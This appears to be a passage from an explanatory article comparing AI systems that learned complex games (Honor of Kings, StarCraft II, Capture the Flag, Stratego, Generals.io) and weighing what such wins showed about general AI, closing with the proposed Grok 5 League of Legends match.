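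| | 1v1 system (2019) | 5v5 system (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | One per training run | 40, in any line-up |
| GPUs | 48 per hero | 320 |
| Processor cores | 18,000 per hero | 35,000 |
| Training time | About 80 hours per hero | 336 hours |
| Games against professionals | Won 15 of 16 | Won 40 of 42 |
| Games against the public | Won 2,096 of 2,100 (99.8%) | Won 627,280 of 642,047 (97.7%) |

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Tencent's program for the team game. Tencent kept much of this design and used one network to control all five heroes, as OpenAI had. It split the estimate of future rewards into five parts, including one for gold and experience and one for attacking buildings. During training, it also gave the part of the network that makes these estimates information about hidden enemies. This is fair because the program doesn't use the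 estimates when it plays a real match.

Most of the other changes dealt with the number of line-ups. Tencent first tried OpenAI's approach of drawing heroes at random for each practice match. With 20 heroes this worked, in 192 hours. With 40 it had still not converged after 480 hours, and the program was 400 rating points short of the target, a gap at which the weaker side wins about one game in eleven. Tencent then trained in three stages:

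1. It divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two evenly matched teams, using records of human games. A separate, smaller network learned each of these four fixed match-ups.
2. One larger network learned to imitate all four of these teachers. It played the matches itself, and the teachers supplied the action probabilities and reward estimates it should have produced.
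3. The combined network continued with random line-ups from the whole pool.

This took 336 hours and came close to the target. A tree search like the one Chen and colleagues described chose the heroes before a match. The search's line-ups won 68% of 1,000 matches against line-ups of the heroes with the highest win rates.

The training times allow a rough separation of teamwork from variety, which OpenAI's figures do not. A network for one fixed 5v5 match-up settled after about 72 hours on half of the hardware. In GPU-hours, the three tasks cost

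$$48 \times 80 = 3{,}840, \qquad 160 \times 72 = 11{,}520, \qquad 320 \times 336 = 107{,}520$$

for a duel with one hero, a team game with fixed line-ups, and a team game with 40 heroes. Moving from the duel to fixed teams tripled the cost, and moving from fixed teams to a free choice of heroes multiplied it by another nine. The first step is the less certain one. In the 1v1 system ordinary processors chose the heroes' actions, while in the 5v5 system GPUs did, and Tencent may have used different GPUs a year later. But the pattern agrees with OpenAI's own figures, by which the June 2018 system with five fixed heroes took only slightly more computation than the 1v1 program, although it had beaten only amateurs and semi-professionals.

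Game length seems to have mattered less than one would expect. Tencent's discount factor was 0.997 in the duel and 0.998 in the team game, so in both a reward lost half its weight within about a minute. OpenAI had increased this half-life to almost ten minutes by the time it played OG. A program with a short horizon can evidently beat professionals in this kind of team game, provided that it receives shaped rewards for progress during the game.

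The matches against professionals also address some of the objections to OpenAI's win over OG. Professional teams played the program every week for ten weeks, chose from 40 heroes, could buy any item, and were encouraged to try different strategies. This was closer to the long series that OG's captain had wanted, though no single team played all 42 games. The program reacted in 193 milliseconds and made 80.5 actions a minute, compared with 80.3 for top players. However, the 40 heroes were fewer than half of the 101 in *Honor of Kings* at the time.

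Against the public, the 5v5 program lost about twelve times as often as the 1v1 program. This was the reverse of OpenAI's experience, but the conditions of the two trials differed. Tencent showed the 1v1 program at a trade fair in Shanghai, where any ranked player could try to win a 600-dollar phone. Tencent opened the 5v5 trial only to players near the game's highest rank and let them play repeatedly for five days.

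Variety can also make a one-versus-one game hard for AI. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) offers researchers the game's 1v1 mode, which has no teammates, with more than 20 heroes to test whether one program can cope with changing heroes and opponents.

### StarCraft II and the league

StarCraft II is the best evidence that a 1v1 game can be as demanding as a team game. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays without teammates, but at each step it must choose an action type, which of its units will carry it out, a target, and when to next observe the game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate about $10^{26}$ possible choices per step. A match lasts about ten minutes and contains thousands of actions.

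Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar began with human games. It learned to imitate 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22%, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. The human games were meant to help it explore different strategies. If a program that fights well with ground units tries aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training discourages aircraft before the program has learned to use them well. AlphaStar therefore received extra rewards for following human players' opening plans and a penalty for straying far from human habits. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the weakest opponent built into the game.

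Plain self-play had a second problem, which DeepMind explained with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then beats paper with scissors, and eventually returns to rock. It keeps beating its latest version without getting any better. StarCraft has many such cycles because each kind of army is strong against some armies and weak against others. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained by plain self-play had a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also played its past versions. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

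DeepMind's answer was to train a league of agents with different jobs:

- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, try to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past members of the league.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat.

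An exploiter can be useful without being a good player. If it wins with one reckless early attack, the main agent has to learn to stop that attack. Exploiters were often reset to the imitation network after joining the league, which kept them from all settling on the same strategy.

A main agent $A$ met a past opponent $B$ with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the chance that $A$ beats $B$ and $p$ is positive. With $p = 2$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time has weight 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has weight 0.01, so $A$ meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. OpenAI Five also favoured past versions that could still beat it, but it had no exploiters. In DeepMind's smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

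The full league trained twelve agents at a time for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and produced almost 900 saved players. As in Tencent's team system, hidden information was handled specially during training, when the network that estimated the chance of winning had access to the opponent's side of the game. In a separate test, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

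Vinyals and colleagues then entered the finished agents anonymously on the game's public server, where the agents played 90 games. AlphaStar saw the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of players. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so up to 180 of them may have been better. Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its opponents had no chance to study it. Komincz, the professional who had lost to an earlier version, said he could still spot weaknesses.

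AlphaStar thus reached a lower level than OpenAI Five and Tencent's 5v5 program, even though its game had no teammates. But it played StarCraft II without simplified rules, whereas both team systems had restricted hero pools. A 2023 follow-up, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave the exploiters specific goals but still called superhuman play in games of this size "extremely difficult".

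### A real-time game without a league

Generals.io has real-time play and fog of war too, but little of StarCraft's variety. Two players on a grid move armies in half-second turns and try to capture each other's "general", or base. Each sees only the squares next to their own territory, along with a public count of the opponent's land and soldiers. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program with plain self-play, using no league or past opponents, no human games, and no reward except for winning or losing.

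An untrained agent moving at random almost never finds a base 17 or more steps away, so it never learns what winning is. The first practice games therefore put the bases two to six squares apart, and four later stages increased the distance.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial. It lost about a quarter of its games against the first player, so it was less dominant over humans than the best Go programs are.

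This result suggests that real-time play and fog of war alone don't explain the difficulty. It also raises doubts about the need for leagues, though not for StarCraft II, where a player has to master three races and many kinds of army. The two games also differ in simulation speed. The Straka simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU, while the Dota 2 engine takes milliseconds per step.

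### Teammates who see different things

OpenAI Five's heroes saw nearly the same things, which removed much of the coordination problem, but DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents did not have this shared view. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how they were trained on a version of the shooter *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base as often as they can in five minutes. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base.

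Each agent saw an 84-by-84-pixel image of what was in front of it and chose from 540 possible actions 15 times a second. It could not see its teammate's view or exchange messages with its teammate. Every match took place on a newly generated map, so the agents could not memorise a route.

The researchers trained 30 agents together and drew teammates and opponents from this group, preferring players of similar skill. Unlike an agent trained with copies of itself, each agent had to cope with teammates that had learned separately. Each agent also had its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Agents that fell behind copied a stronger agent's network and reward weights, with small random changes. This process kept the reward weights that helped win matches, so nobody had to tune them by hand.

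In comparison runs, an agent that played only with copies of itself and received a reward only for the result learned nothing useful. When the game's ordinary points were the reward, it improved but stopped short of the level of strong human players. Agents trained with the full method passed that level after fewer than 200,000 games. Each agent played about 450,000 games in all, or a little over four years of play, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five.

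In a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per match on average than a pair of agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a partner. The agents' reactions and aim explain part of this. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also tested agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won 21% of their games against them.

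Two professional game testers tried to find a weakness in the original agents. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games on maps that changed every match, but on one fixed map they won consistently after six hours. They had drawn the routes the agents used most and talked to each other constantly to avoid them. Changing the maps made the agents harder to beat because the testers could not prepare in advance.

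The experiment doesn't support IEEE Spectrum's description of the shooter as a "far harder challenge" than chess and Go, because the agents needed only a modest number of short matches and no professional *Quake* team took part. It does show that agents with private views could learn to cooperate in this game with that much practice, even though in complexity theory private information makes teams much harder than single players.

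### Poker, Stratego and card partnerships

The effect of hidden information is easier to see in board and card games, because they are not played in real time. In Go, the best move depends only on the position, but in a game with hidden information it also depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces. In Stratego, for example, advancing a weak piece as if it were strong frightens an opponent only if the player usually advances strong ones, so the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs.

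Poker programs dealt with this by keeping track of every hand a player might hold. In Texas hold'em each player has two private cards, so there are only

$$\binom{52}{2} = 1{,}326$$

possible hands. The program Libratus beat professionals at the two-player form in 2017, and a related program did so at a table of six in 2019. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ ways to do it. As Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out, the cost of the poker methods grows with the number of possibilities, which rules them out for Stratego.

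DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that it was the first to play at the level of human experts, and it ranked third on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The best humans remained ahead until 2025, when Ataraxos, a program built by Sokota and colleagues, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and received a bonus for each win.

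Ataraxos avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem without a league. During self-play, a penalty pulls its choices toward random play, and both the penalty and the size of each update shrink over time. In rock-paper-scissors, such a penalty moves the player toward an even mixture of the three moves instead of letting it cycle among them. A second network is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces from this network and simulates play from each candidate move.

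Training cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of the cost of training DeepNash. AI took six years longer to master Stratego, a turn-based board game for two people, than the restricted 5v5 game of Dota 2, and a small university team was the one to do it. Stratego looks harder than team Dota if judged by date, but far easier if judged by training cost. The most likely explanation is that researchers had lacked a good method rather than enough computing power.

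The same approach also worked in team games, without a new method for handling teammates. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own, Ataraxos set new records for two to five players. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" who can't see each other's cards play against a "landlord", it beat the best earlier programs. But these tests compared programs only with other programs, and the partners had trained together, so the results are weak evidence of how well Ataraxos would play with strangers or against expert humans.

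Bridge would be a better test of teamwork, since the theorems about teams apply to it and it doesn't require speed. In a 2022 challenge in Paris, the program NooK outscored eight bridge champions at playing out the cards. But the contest omitted most of the teamwork, because it had no bidding, in which partners tell each other about their hands.

### Which ingredients mattered

The table orders the games by the date of the result.

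| Game | Hidden information | Real time | Length | What varied | Level reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 1v1 | None | No | About 150 moves | Nothing | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 2016 |
| Texas hold'em, two players | Two cards each | No | A few bets per hand | The cards | Beat professionals | 2017 |
| Dota 2, 1v1 | Fog | Yes | About 10 minutes | Nothing (one hero) | Beat professionals | 2017 |
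| Capture the Flag, 2v2 | Separate view for each player | Yes | 5 minutes | The map | Beat strong amateurs | 2018 |
| Dota 2, 5v5 | Fog, with vision shared in a team | Yes | About 45 minutes | 17 heroes | Beat the world champions 2–0 | 2019 |
| *Honor of Kings*, 1v1 | Fog | Yes | About 7 minutes | One hero per program | Beat five professionals | 2019 |
| StarCraft II, 1v1 | Fog | Yes | About 10 minutes | Three races, many kinds of army | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 2019 |
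| *Honor of Kings*, 5v5 | Fog, with vision shared in a team | Yes | Longer than 1v1 | 40 heroes | Won 40 of 42 games against professionals | 2020 |
| Stratego, 1v1 | 40 pieces each | No | Over 1,000 moves in self-play | The starting arrangement | Beat the top player 15–1, with 4 draws | 2025 |
| Generals.io, 1v1 | Fog | Yes | At most 17 minutes in training | The map | Beat the two strongest players | 2026 |

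The number of teammates does not explain well which games were difficult for AI. StarCraft II and Stratego gave researchers more trouble than Capture the Flag, although neither has teammates. Real-time play is an equally poor explanation, since Generals.io is played in real time and took little computation to learn. Variety has the strongest support. It accounts for most of the extra computation in Tencent's experiments, where the game and the laboratory stayed the same, and it is the clearest difference between StarCraft II and Generals.io. The amount of hidden information mattered in Stratego, at least until better methods were developed. Long matches increased the computation needed mainly when the game was also slow to simulate.

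These systems were not compared under controlled conditions. Their budgets ranged from 672 GPU-hours for Generals.io to about 400,000 TPU-hours for AlphaStar, and the newer chips are much faster. Methods also improved, so a team in 2026 might train a system to play StarCraft II with far less compute than DeepMind used. "Beat professionals" means different things in a game with a large professional scene and in one with a few thousand regular players. Laboratories also restricted the games they found too hard, which makes the hardest games look easier in this table.

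Generals.io would be a good game for properly measuring the effect of teammates, because its simulator already supports 2v2 under almost the same rules as 1v1. The 2v2 mode runs at nearly half the speed of 1v1, and Straka and colleagues have left training in it for future work.

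## What the milestone was taken to show about general AI

Many researchers followed the Dota 2 and StarCraft II matches because they hoped these games would lead toward general AI, meaning systems that can handle most of the tasks people can. They expected existing methods to fail, so winning would require inventing better ones. They also thought that a program that could handle a long, messy, partly hidden game could handle other messy problems. The expectation that existing methods would fail proved wrong within a year of the 1v1 match, which changed what people could reasonably conclude from a win.

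### What experts forecast

The fullest record of expert opinion from before these wins is a 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked machine-learning researchers when AI would pass various milestones, and 352 took part, according to the journalist Gus Lubin. The median answer gave AI a 50% chance of winning at StarCraft within six years, or by about 2022.

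That number came from few people, because each respondent saw only some of the milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists statistics for a group of twelve. Their median was five years for a 50% chance and ten years for a 90% chance. The middle half of the answers for a 50% chance lay between 4 and 8.5 years, but one person said 60.

AlphaStar beat a professional in December 2018, more than three years ahead of the headline forecast, so the experts were too cautious about professional-level play. But AlphaStar never met the strict wording of the survey's question, which was about beating the best human players at least half the time using only a video of the screen. AlphaStar received much of its information as lists of units, and although it finished above 99.8% of ranked players, some still ranked higher.

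Past progress was also a poor guide to when programs would match professionals. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner level to a high professional level, counting from the game's release in 1998. For most of that time, professionals beat the programs easily. Anyone who had extended the trend in 2016 would have predicted a date much too late.

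Irpan made one of the few forecasts for 5v5 Dota 2 with both a date and a probability. In June 2018 he gave OpenAI about a 50% chance of beating a professional team at The International that August, and he expected a one-sided match whoever won. OpenAI Five lost both its matches there, though neither was one-sided, and it won its first professional series in October. Irpan's main worry was engineering time. He assumed that OpenAI would have to train a new policy from scratch once it added wards and Roshan, and noted that the calculation would look "a lot nicer" if OpenAI could adapt the old one. OpenAI was able to adapt it using a technique called surgery.

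The forecast about methods failed most clearly. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers, including its own team, had generally believed long matches would require something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy chooses goals, such as taking the middle tower, and another works out the individual moves. If the upper policy chose a new goal every 30 seconds, it would make 90 decisions in a 45-minute match instead of 20,000, and it would be much easier to tell which of them had led to victory. Irpan joked that everyone in reinforcement learning eventually decides that the field has to solve hierarchical learning and exploration, the problem of finding good actions the agent has never tried.

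Experiments of the time gave good reason for this belief. OpenAI listed the half-life of rewards, meaning the time a reward takes to lose half its weight, in some well-known work. The longest half-life was 0.5 seconds in the paper that introduced PPO, 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, a method for Atari games, and 46 seconds in *Observe and Look Further*. OpenAI Five used plain PPO with a half-life of five minutes, 600 times the longest in the original PPO paper.

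The survey by Grace and colleagues also suggests that most experts did not expect general AI to follow soon after a win at StarCraft. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, almost four decades later than their forecast for StarCraft.

### From one game to everything else

OpenAI argued, roughly, that a program that wins at Dota 2 must have some way of dealing with difficulties also found in real-world tasks, and that the same way should work elsewhere. Both the game and those tasks last a long time, hide much of what matters and don't come in turns, while chess and Go lack most of these features. OpenAI wrote that real-world AI would have to face challenges found in Dota 2 but not in chess, Go, Atari games or the simulated robots that researchers commonly used as tests. Brockman told The Outline that a program with no time to pause can't rely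 on search and needs a kind of "artificial instinct". His team hypothesized that a solution to this problem would apply outside the game.

The argument could mean that the trained network was general and could do other jobs, or that the training method was general and could produce other networks for other jobs. In its June post, OpenAI hoped that "systems" which solve complex video games would be highly general, which suggests the first meaning. Brockman's examples in August all fit the second. The difference is large. OpenAI Five's network took in lists of Dota units and put out Dota commands, so it couldn't have played even a simple game like noughts and crosses.

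A game's resemblance to the world isn't enough to show that even the method would work outside the game. Dota 2 involves long plans and hidden information, as business and war do, but it also has a score, can be restarted at will and can run in thousands of copies at once. Nobody can start the same company ten million times to find the best opening strategy. A method that needs these conditions may handle hidden information well and still be useless for most tasks that involve it.

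Probability theory shows what a win could tell us. Let $G$ be the claim that a method is general, in the sense that it would work on many real tasks, and let $W$ be a win at Dota 2. Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(G\mid W)}{P(\neg G\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid G)}{P(W\mid \neg G)}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}.$$

Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that OpenAI's method is general, so the odds are 1 to 9. If they think a general method would win half the time and a narrow one only 5% of the time, a win multiplies the odds by ten, raising their confidence to 10/19, or about 53%. But if they think a narrow method with enough practice would also win half the time, their confidence stays at 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends mainly on how likely a narrow method was to win. In 2017 most researchers thought a narrow method was very unlikely to win.

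Irpan made a similar point in 2017, without the formula. His example was a program that completes *Pokémon Red* in record time by following a flowchart that a human designed. Researchers would learn nothing about machine learning from it, so one has to know how a program works to judge its victory. He thought the best games for research were those that nobody could win without new techniques, and he counted Go among them. By this standard, Dota 2 turned out to be a worse research game than he had expected.

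### The reaction in 2018

The June 2018 announcement drew the most attention, although OpenAI Five had so far beaten only amateurs and a semi-professional team, in matches where both sides played the same five heroes. Kahn (2018), in *Bot Conquers E-Gamer Teams in AI Breakthrough*, called the result a milestone in computer science that put OpenAI ahead of other groups in games combining quick action, strategy, hidden information and team play. Two days after the announcement, Business Insider India's *Bill Gates hails 'huge milestone' for AI* (2018) reported that Gates thought the result was a big deal because winning had required teamwork and collaboration.

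Teamwork was probably the wrong thing to single out, because OpenAI Five's heroes were copies of the same network with nearly the same view of the game, and so had far less to coordinate than five people do. Brockman made a narrower claim in MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018). He said that coordination can emerge "very naturally out of the incentives", which fairly describes what a shared reward did for the five copies. The same article suggested that teams of algorithms might outmanoeuvre opponents in online trading and ad bidding.

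Noam Brown, who had worked on superhuman poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, assessed the result more cautiously in that article. He thought beating even strong amateurs was impressive, mainly because Dota 2 is such a large game with so much hidden information. He would call it a major achievement if the system could beat humans consistently, but he warned that people might find weaknesses in its style if they had enough time. The team that won ten games in the Arena the following April did find such weaknesses. As the next challenge, Brown wanted to see programs play games in which the players talk to each other, such as Diplomacy, where they negotiate and break alliances.

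Some players thought the milestone was advertising. The Wire quoted a commenter, conquer69, who said OpenAI had restricted the game because humans would otherwise win, and that winning brought the company free publicity. The outlet's technology and business editor, Anuj Srivas, agreed. They were right in the short term, since OpenAI Five lost in August after most of the restrictions had gone. But it beat professionals under the same looser rules six weeks later. The criticism still applies to the hero pool, which OpenAI never managed to open up.

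### More hardware or better ideas

In its June post, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning could plan over long periods at a large but achievable scale, "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations upon starting ...". This conclusion weakened its original reason for choosing the game. After the match against OG, OpenAI wrote that it had mostly needed scale, and that most of its research effort had gone into making that scale work.

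The writer gwern called the system "incredibly simple" and listed the things it did without: tree search, a learned model of the game, any built-in curiosity, hierarchical learning, imitation of humans, and special methods for training several agents. What remained was PPO, a network with a memory, some reward shaping and a great deal of computation. He passed on an estimate from a Google employee that renting the machines would cost about $2,500 an hour. For the 19 days of training that comes to

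$$2{,}500 \times 24 \times 19 \approx \$1.1\text{ million}.$$

This was a lot for an experiment that might fail, but much less for one that had already worked once. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that anyone considering spending a million dollars on training would now see the decision differently.

Irpan had been sceptical of the "hardware hypothesis", the idea that AI progress is waiting only for faster computers, and had credited AI's abilities about half to hardware and half to software. After the June announcement he moved to 60–40 in favour of hardware. Dota 2 was only part of the reason. The winning entries in a recent OpenAI contest on old console games had also been tuned versions of existing methods. He also argued that a researcher can spend years on hierarchical learning and remain stuck on small problems, whereas buying more processors never hurts and usually helps.

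That seems a reasonable change of opinion, though the split between ideas and hardware can't be measured, because their effects multiply. OpenAI's Rerun became stronger than OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation, since by then the engineers knew what to build. In Stratego the saving was far greater, as Ataraxos overtook the best human for about one five-hundredth of what DeepNash had cost to train. Dota 2 is good evidence that old methods can achieve a lot with enough computation, but much weaker evidence that better methods would not have achieved the same with less.

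Another explanation is that researchers in 2017 had overestimated the difficulty of Dota 2 as well as underestimated reinforcement learning. They worried about long matches because they assumed a program would have to connect an early decision with a victory 45 minutes later, but it could learn from the kills, gold and towers along the way. In gwern's discussion, one reader suspected that training would become hopeless without these intermediate rewards. OpenAI's later experiment, which rewarded only winning, showed that this was too pessimistic.

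The result is not general under either explanation. OpenAI conceded that the method needs an enormous amount of experience, which can be impractical to collect outside a game or simulator. A professional who has played ten hours a day for five years has about two years of playing time. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of playing time, more than 20,000 times as much. gwern was more optimistic, arguing that a program might learn to simulate a task from data when no simulator exists.

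François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a general objection on this weakness in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that unlimited practice lets developers reach almost any level of skill at a single task, so such skill is weak evidence of intelligence. As one example, he pointed out that OpenAI Five handled only a fraction of the heroes and that players who were not champions found ways to beat it within days of its public release. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and amount of practice. By that measure, a program that learned to play Dota 2 passably in a month of play would be more impressive than one that beat the world champions after 45,000 years of play.

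The critics of games as a benchmark and the believers in scale were therefore interpreting the same fact, that computation could replace ideas. OpenAI saw this as good news, while Chollet saw it as the reason the win proved so little.

gwern also saw something troubling in the June result. By running many copies of the game at once, a system could gain a great deal of ability in very little calendar time, and it could do so with serious faults in its code. The version that beat strong amateurs had a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, as OpenAI itself reported. Its engineers thus couldn't infer from a win that the system was working as they intended.

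### What came of the Dota system

In June 2018 OpenAI said it would "ultimately" judge the Dota project by how well the system applied to real-world tasks. By August Brockman had told The Outline that the hypothesis had "turned out to be true", because the same algorithms had taught a robot to handle physical objects.

Rapid, the software OpenAI had built to run PPO on thousands of machines, linked the Dota project to OpenAI's other research. OpenAI designed it to work with any environment that used Gym, a standard interface through which a program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. OpenAI used Rapid for a project on agents that compete with each other, and then to teach a robotic hand to turn a block to a chosen position. It trained the hand's network entirely in simulation, then ran it on a physical hand. Random changes to the simulation helped the network work on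 the physical hand, much as random changes to the heroes' health and speed had helped the Dota programs play against humans.

This was a success for the method, since turning a block has almost nothing in common with Dota 2. But the hand had to be trained from scratch, because nothing OpenAI Five had learned applied to the task, and the training also required a simulator. OpenAI later closed its robotics group. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the group, explained in 2021 that progress was fast in fields with plenty of data and that robotics wasn't one of them.

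PPO was older than the 5v5 project and had many other uses. In 2018, OpenAI used it to score 74,500 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards are so far apart that a beginner almost never finds one. The agent practised from carefully chosen moments in a recording of one human game. This method solved the exploration problem, but it relied on human help and an emulator that could restart the game at any point, which most real tasks don't offer.

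OpenAI's broadly capable systems came from a different line of work. In 2020 it released GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without being trained separately for each task. OpenAI Five had learned one narrow subject from scratch, without data from human games, while GPT-3 had learned a little about almost everything from human writing. Scale mattered greatly for both systems, but GPT-3's breadth came from its data.

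PPO later had a supporting role in training language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank a language model's answers, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used PPO to make the model's answers score better. ChatGPT, released later that year, came out of this work. Since 2024, laboratories have also used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train language models in mathematics and programming, where, as in Dota 2, a computer can score millions of attempts without human judges. There was also some continuity in people, as Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the June 2018 post, later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

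Brockman told The Outline in 2018 that algorithms similar to those then in use would radically change the world, though not in the way people expected. That prediction has held up rather well, unlike the hope that a system that mastered a complex video game would itself be highly general.

Brown's next challenge was also met in 2022, when a team at Meta that included him presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. A language model wrote its messages to other players, and a separate planning program chose its moves. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Self-play had been enough for Dota 2, where the program's five copies never had to explain their moves, but negotiating with people requires a language they already use.

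The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, about four years after StarCraft. AlphaStar's first wins became public in January 2019, and ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. Both forecasts were three or four years too late, but the interval between them was about right. AlphaStar contributed little to ChatGPT, so one milestone did not lead to the other.

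### Grok 5 against a League of Legends team

Elon Musk, whose tweet about the 1v1 match had caused confusion in 2017, proposed a new contest on 25 November 2025. He wanted Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, to play the best human *League of Legends* team in 2026. *League of Legends*, made by Riot Games, is a five-versus-five game similar to Dota 2. Musk said that Grok 5 could play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*).

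Musk set two conditions, quoted in GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*. Grok may look at the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight would, and it may not react or click faster than a human.

T1, the South Korean team that had won the world championship three years in a row, replied that it was ready. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best* reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot, wrote "let's discuss". Sheep Esports found that most people in the scene favoured T1. Former professional player Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok.

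These conditions would remove exact data and fast reactions, the two advantages people had complained about most in OpenAI's matches. Grok would have to read health bars from a picture and move the view to see what was happening elsewhere. If the players could choose from all of the game's more than 160 characters, a win under Musk's rules would be a much stronger result than the win over OG.

Musk didn't say whether one copy of Grok would control all five characters or whether five copies would each watch their own screen. Five copies would have trouble coordinating, because each would see different things and might not be able to tell the others in time. He also didn't say how many games the teams would play, which matters if T1 needs a few losses to find a weakness.

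The largest gap concerns how much practice the model gets. A model that learned *League of Legends* from its instructions and a few trial games would be general in a way that OpenAI Five was not. But xAI apparently planned to give Grok more training than that. Kotaku, citing an investigation by Business Insider, reported that by the end of 2025 the company had a "war room" devoted to teaching Grok the game. Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge* adds that the goal was to reach Challenger, the highest rank. If engineers train a model on one game for months and it then wins, the win will show roughly what OpenAI Five's win showed in 2019, except that the new model will have used a camera instead of a data feed.

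No match had been reported by early December 2026, and Grok 5 was not out. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) had given the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, even the smaller step to Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November 2026, partly because xAI had rewritten its software. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article of 7 December, described Grok 5 as still unreleased and recalled that Musk had once put its chance of reaching general AI at about 10%. In November he thought the model might overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months, which points to January or February 2027. A match in 2026 therefore looks very unlikely, though the delay doesn't indicate who would win.

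### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the foundation that grew out of Chollet's work, comes closer to measuring what Musk promised than a match against T1 would. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Much of Chollet's complaint about OpenAI Five does not apply to a language model that does well on such a test, because the model works out an unfamiliar game while playing it, without thousands of years of practice at that game. The argument in 2018 was that mastering a hard game would produce general ability, but a language model has the general ability first, and any skill at new games follows from it.

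ARC-AGI-3 still leaves out most of what attracted researchers to Dota 2 in 2017. It has no teammates and no human opponents who study the program's habits, and its games don't advance until the player moves. A model can take two seconds to choose a move without any disadvantage, while a *League of Legends* professional could react about eight times in those two seconds.
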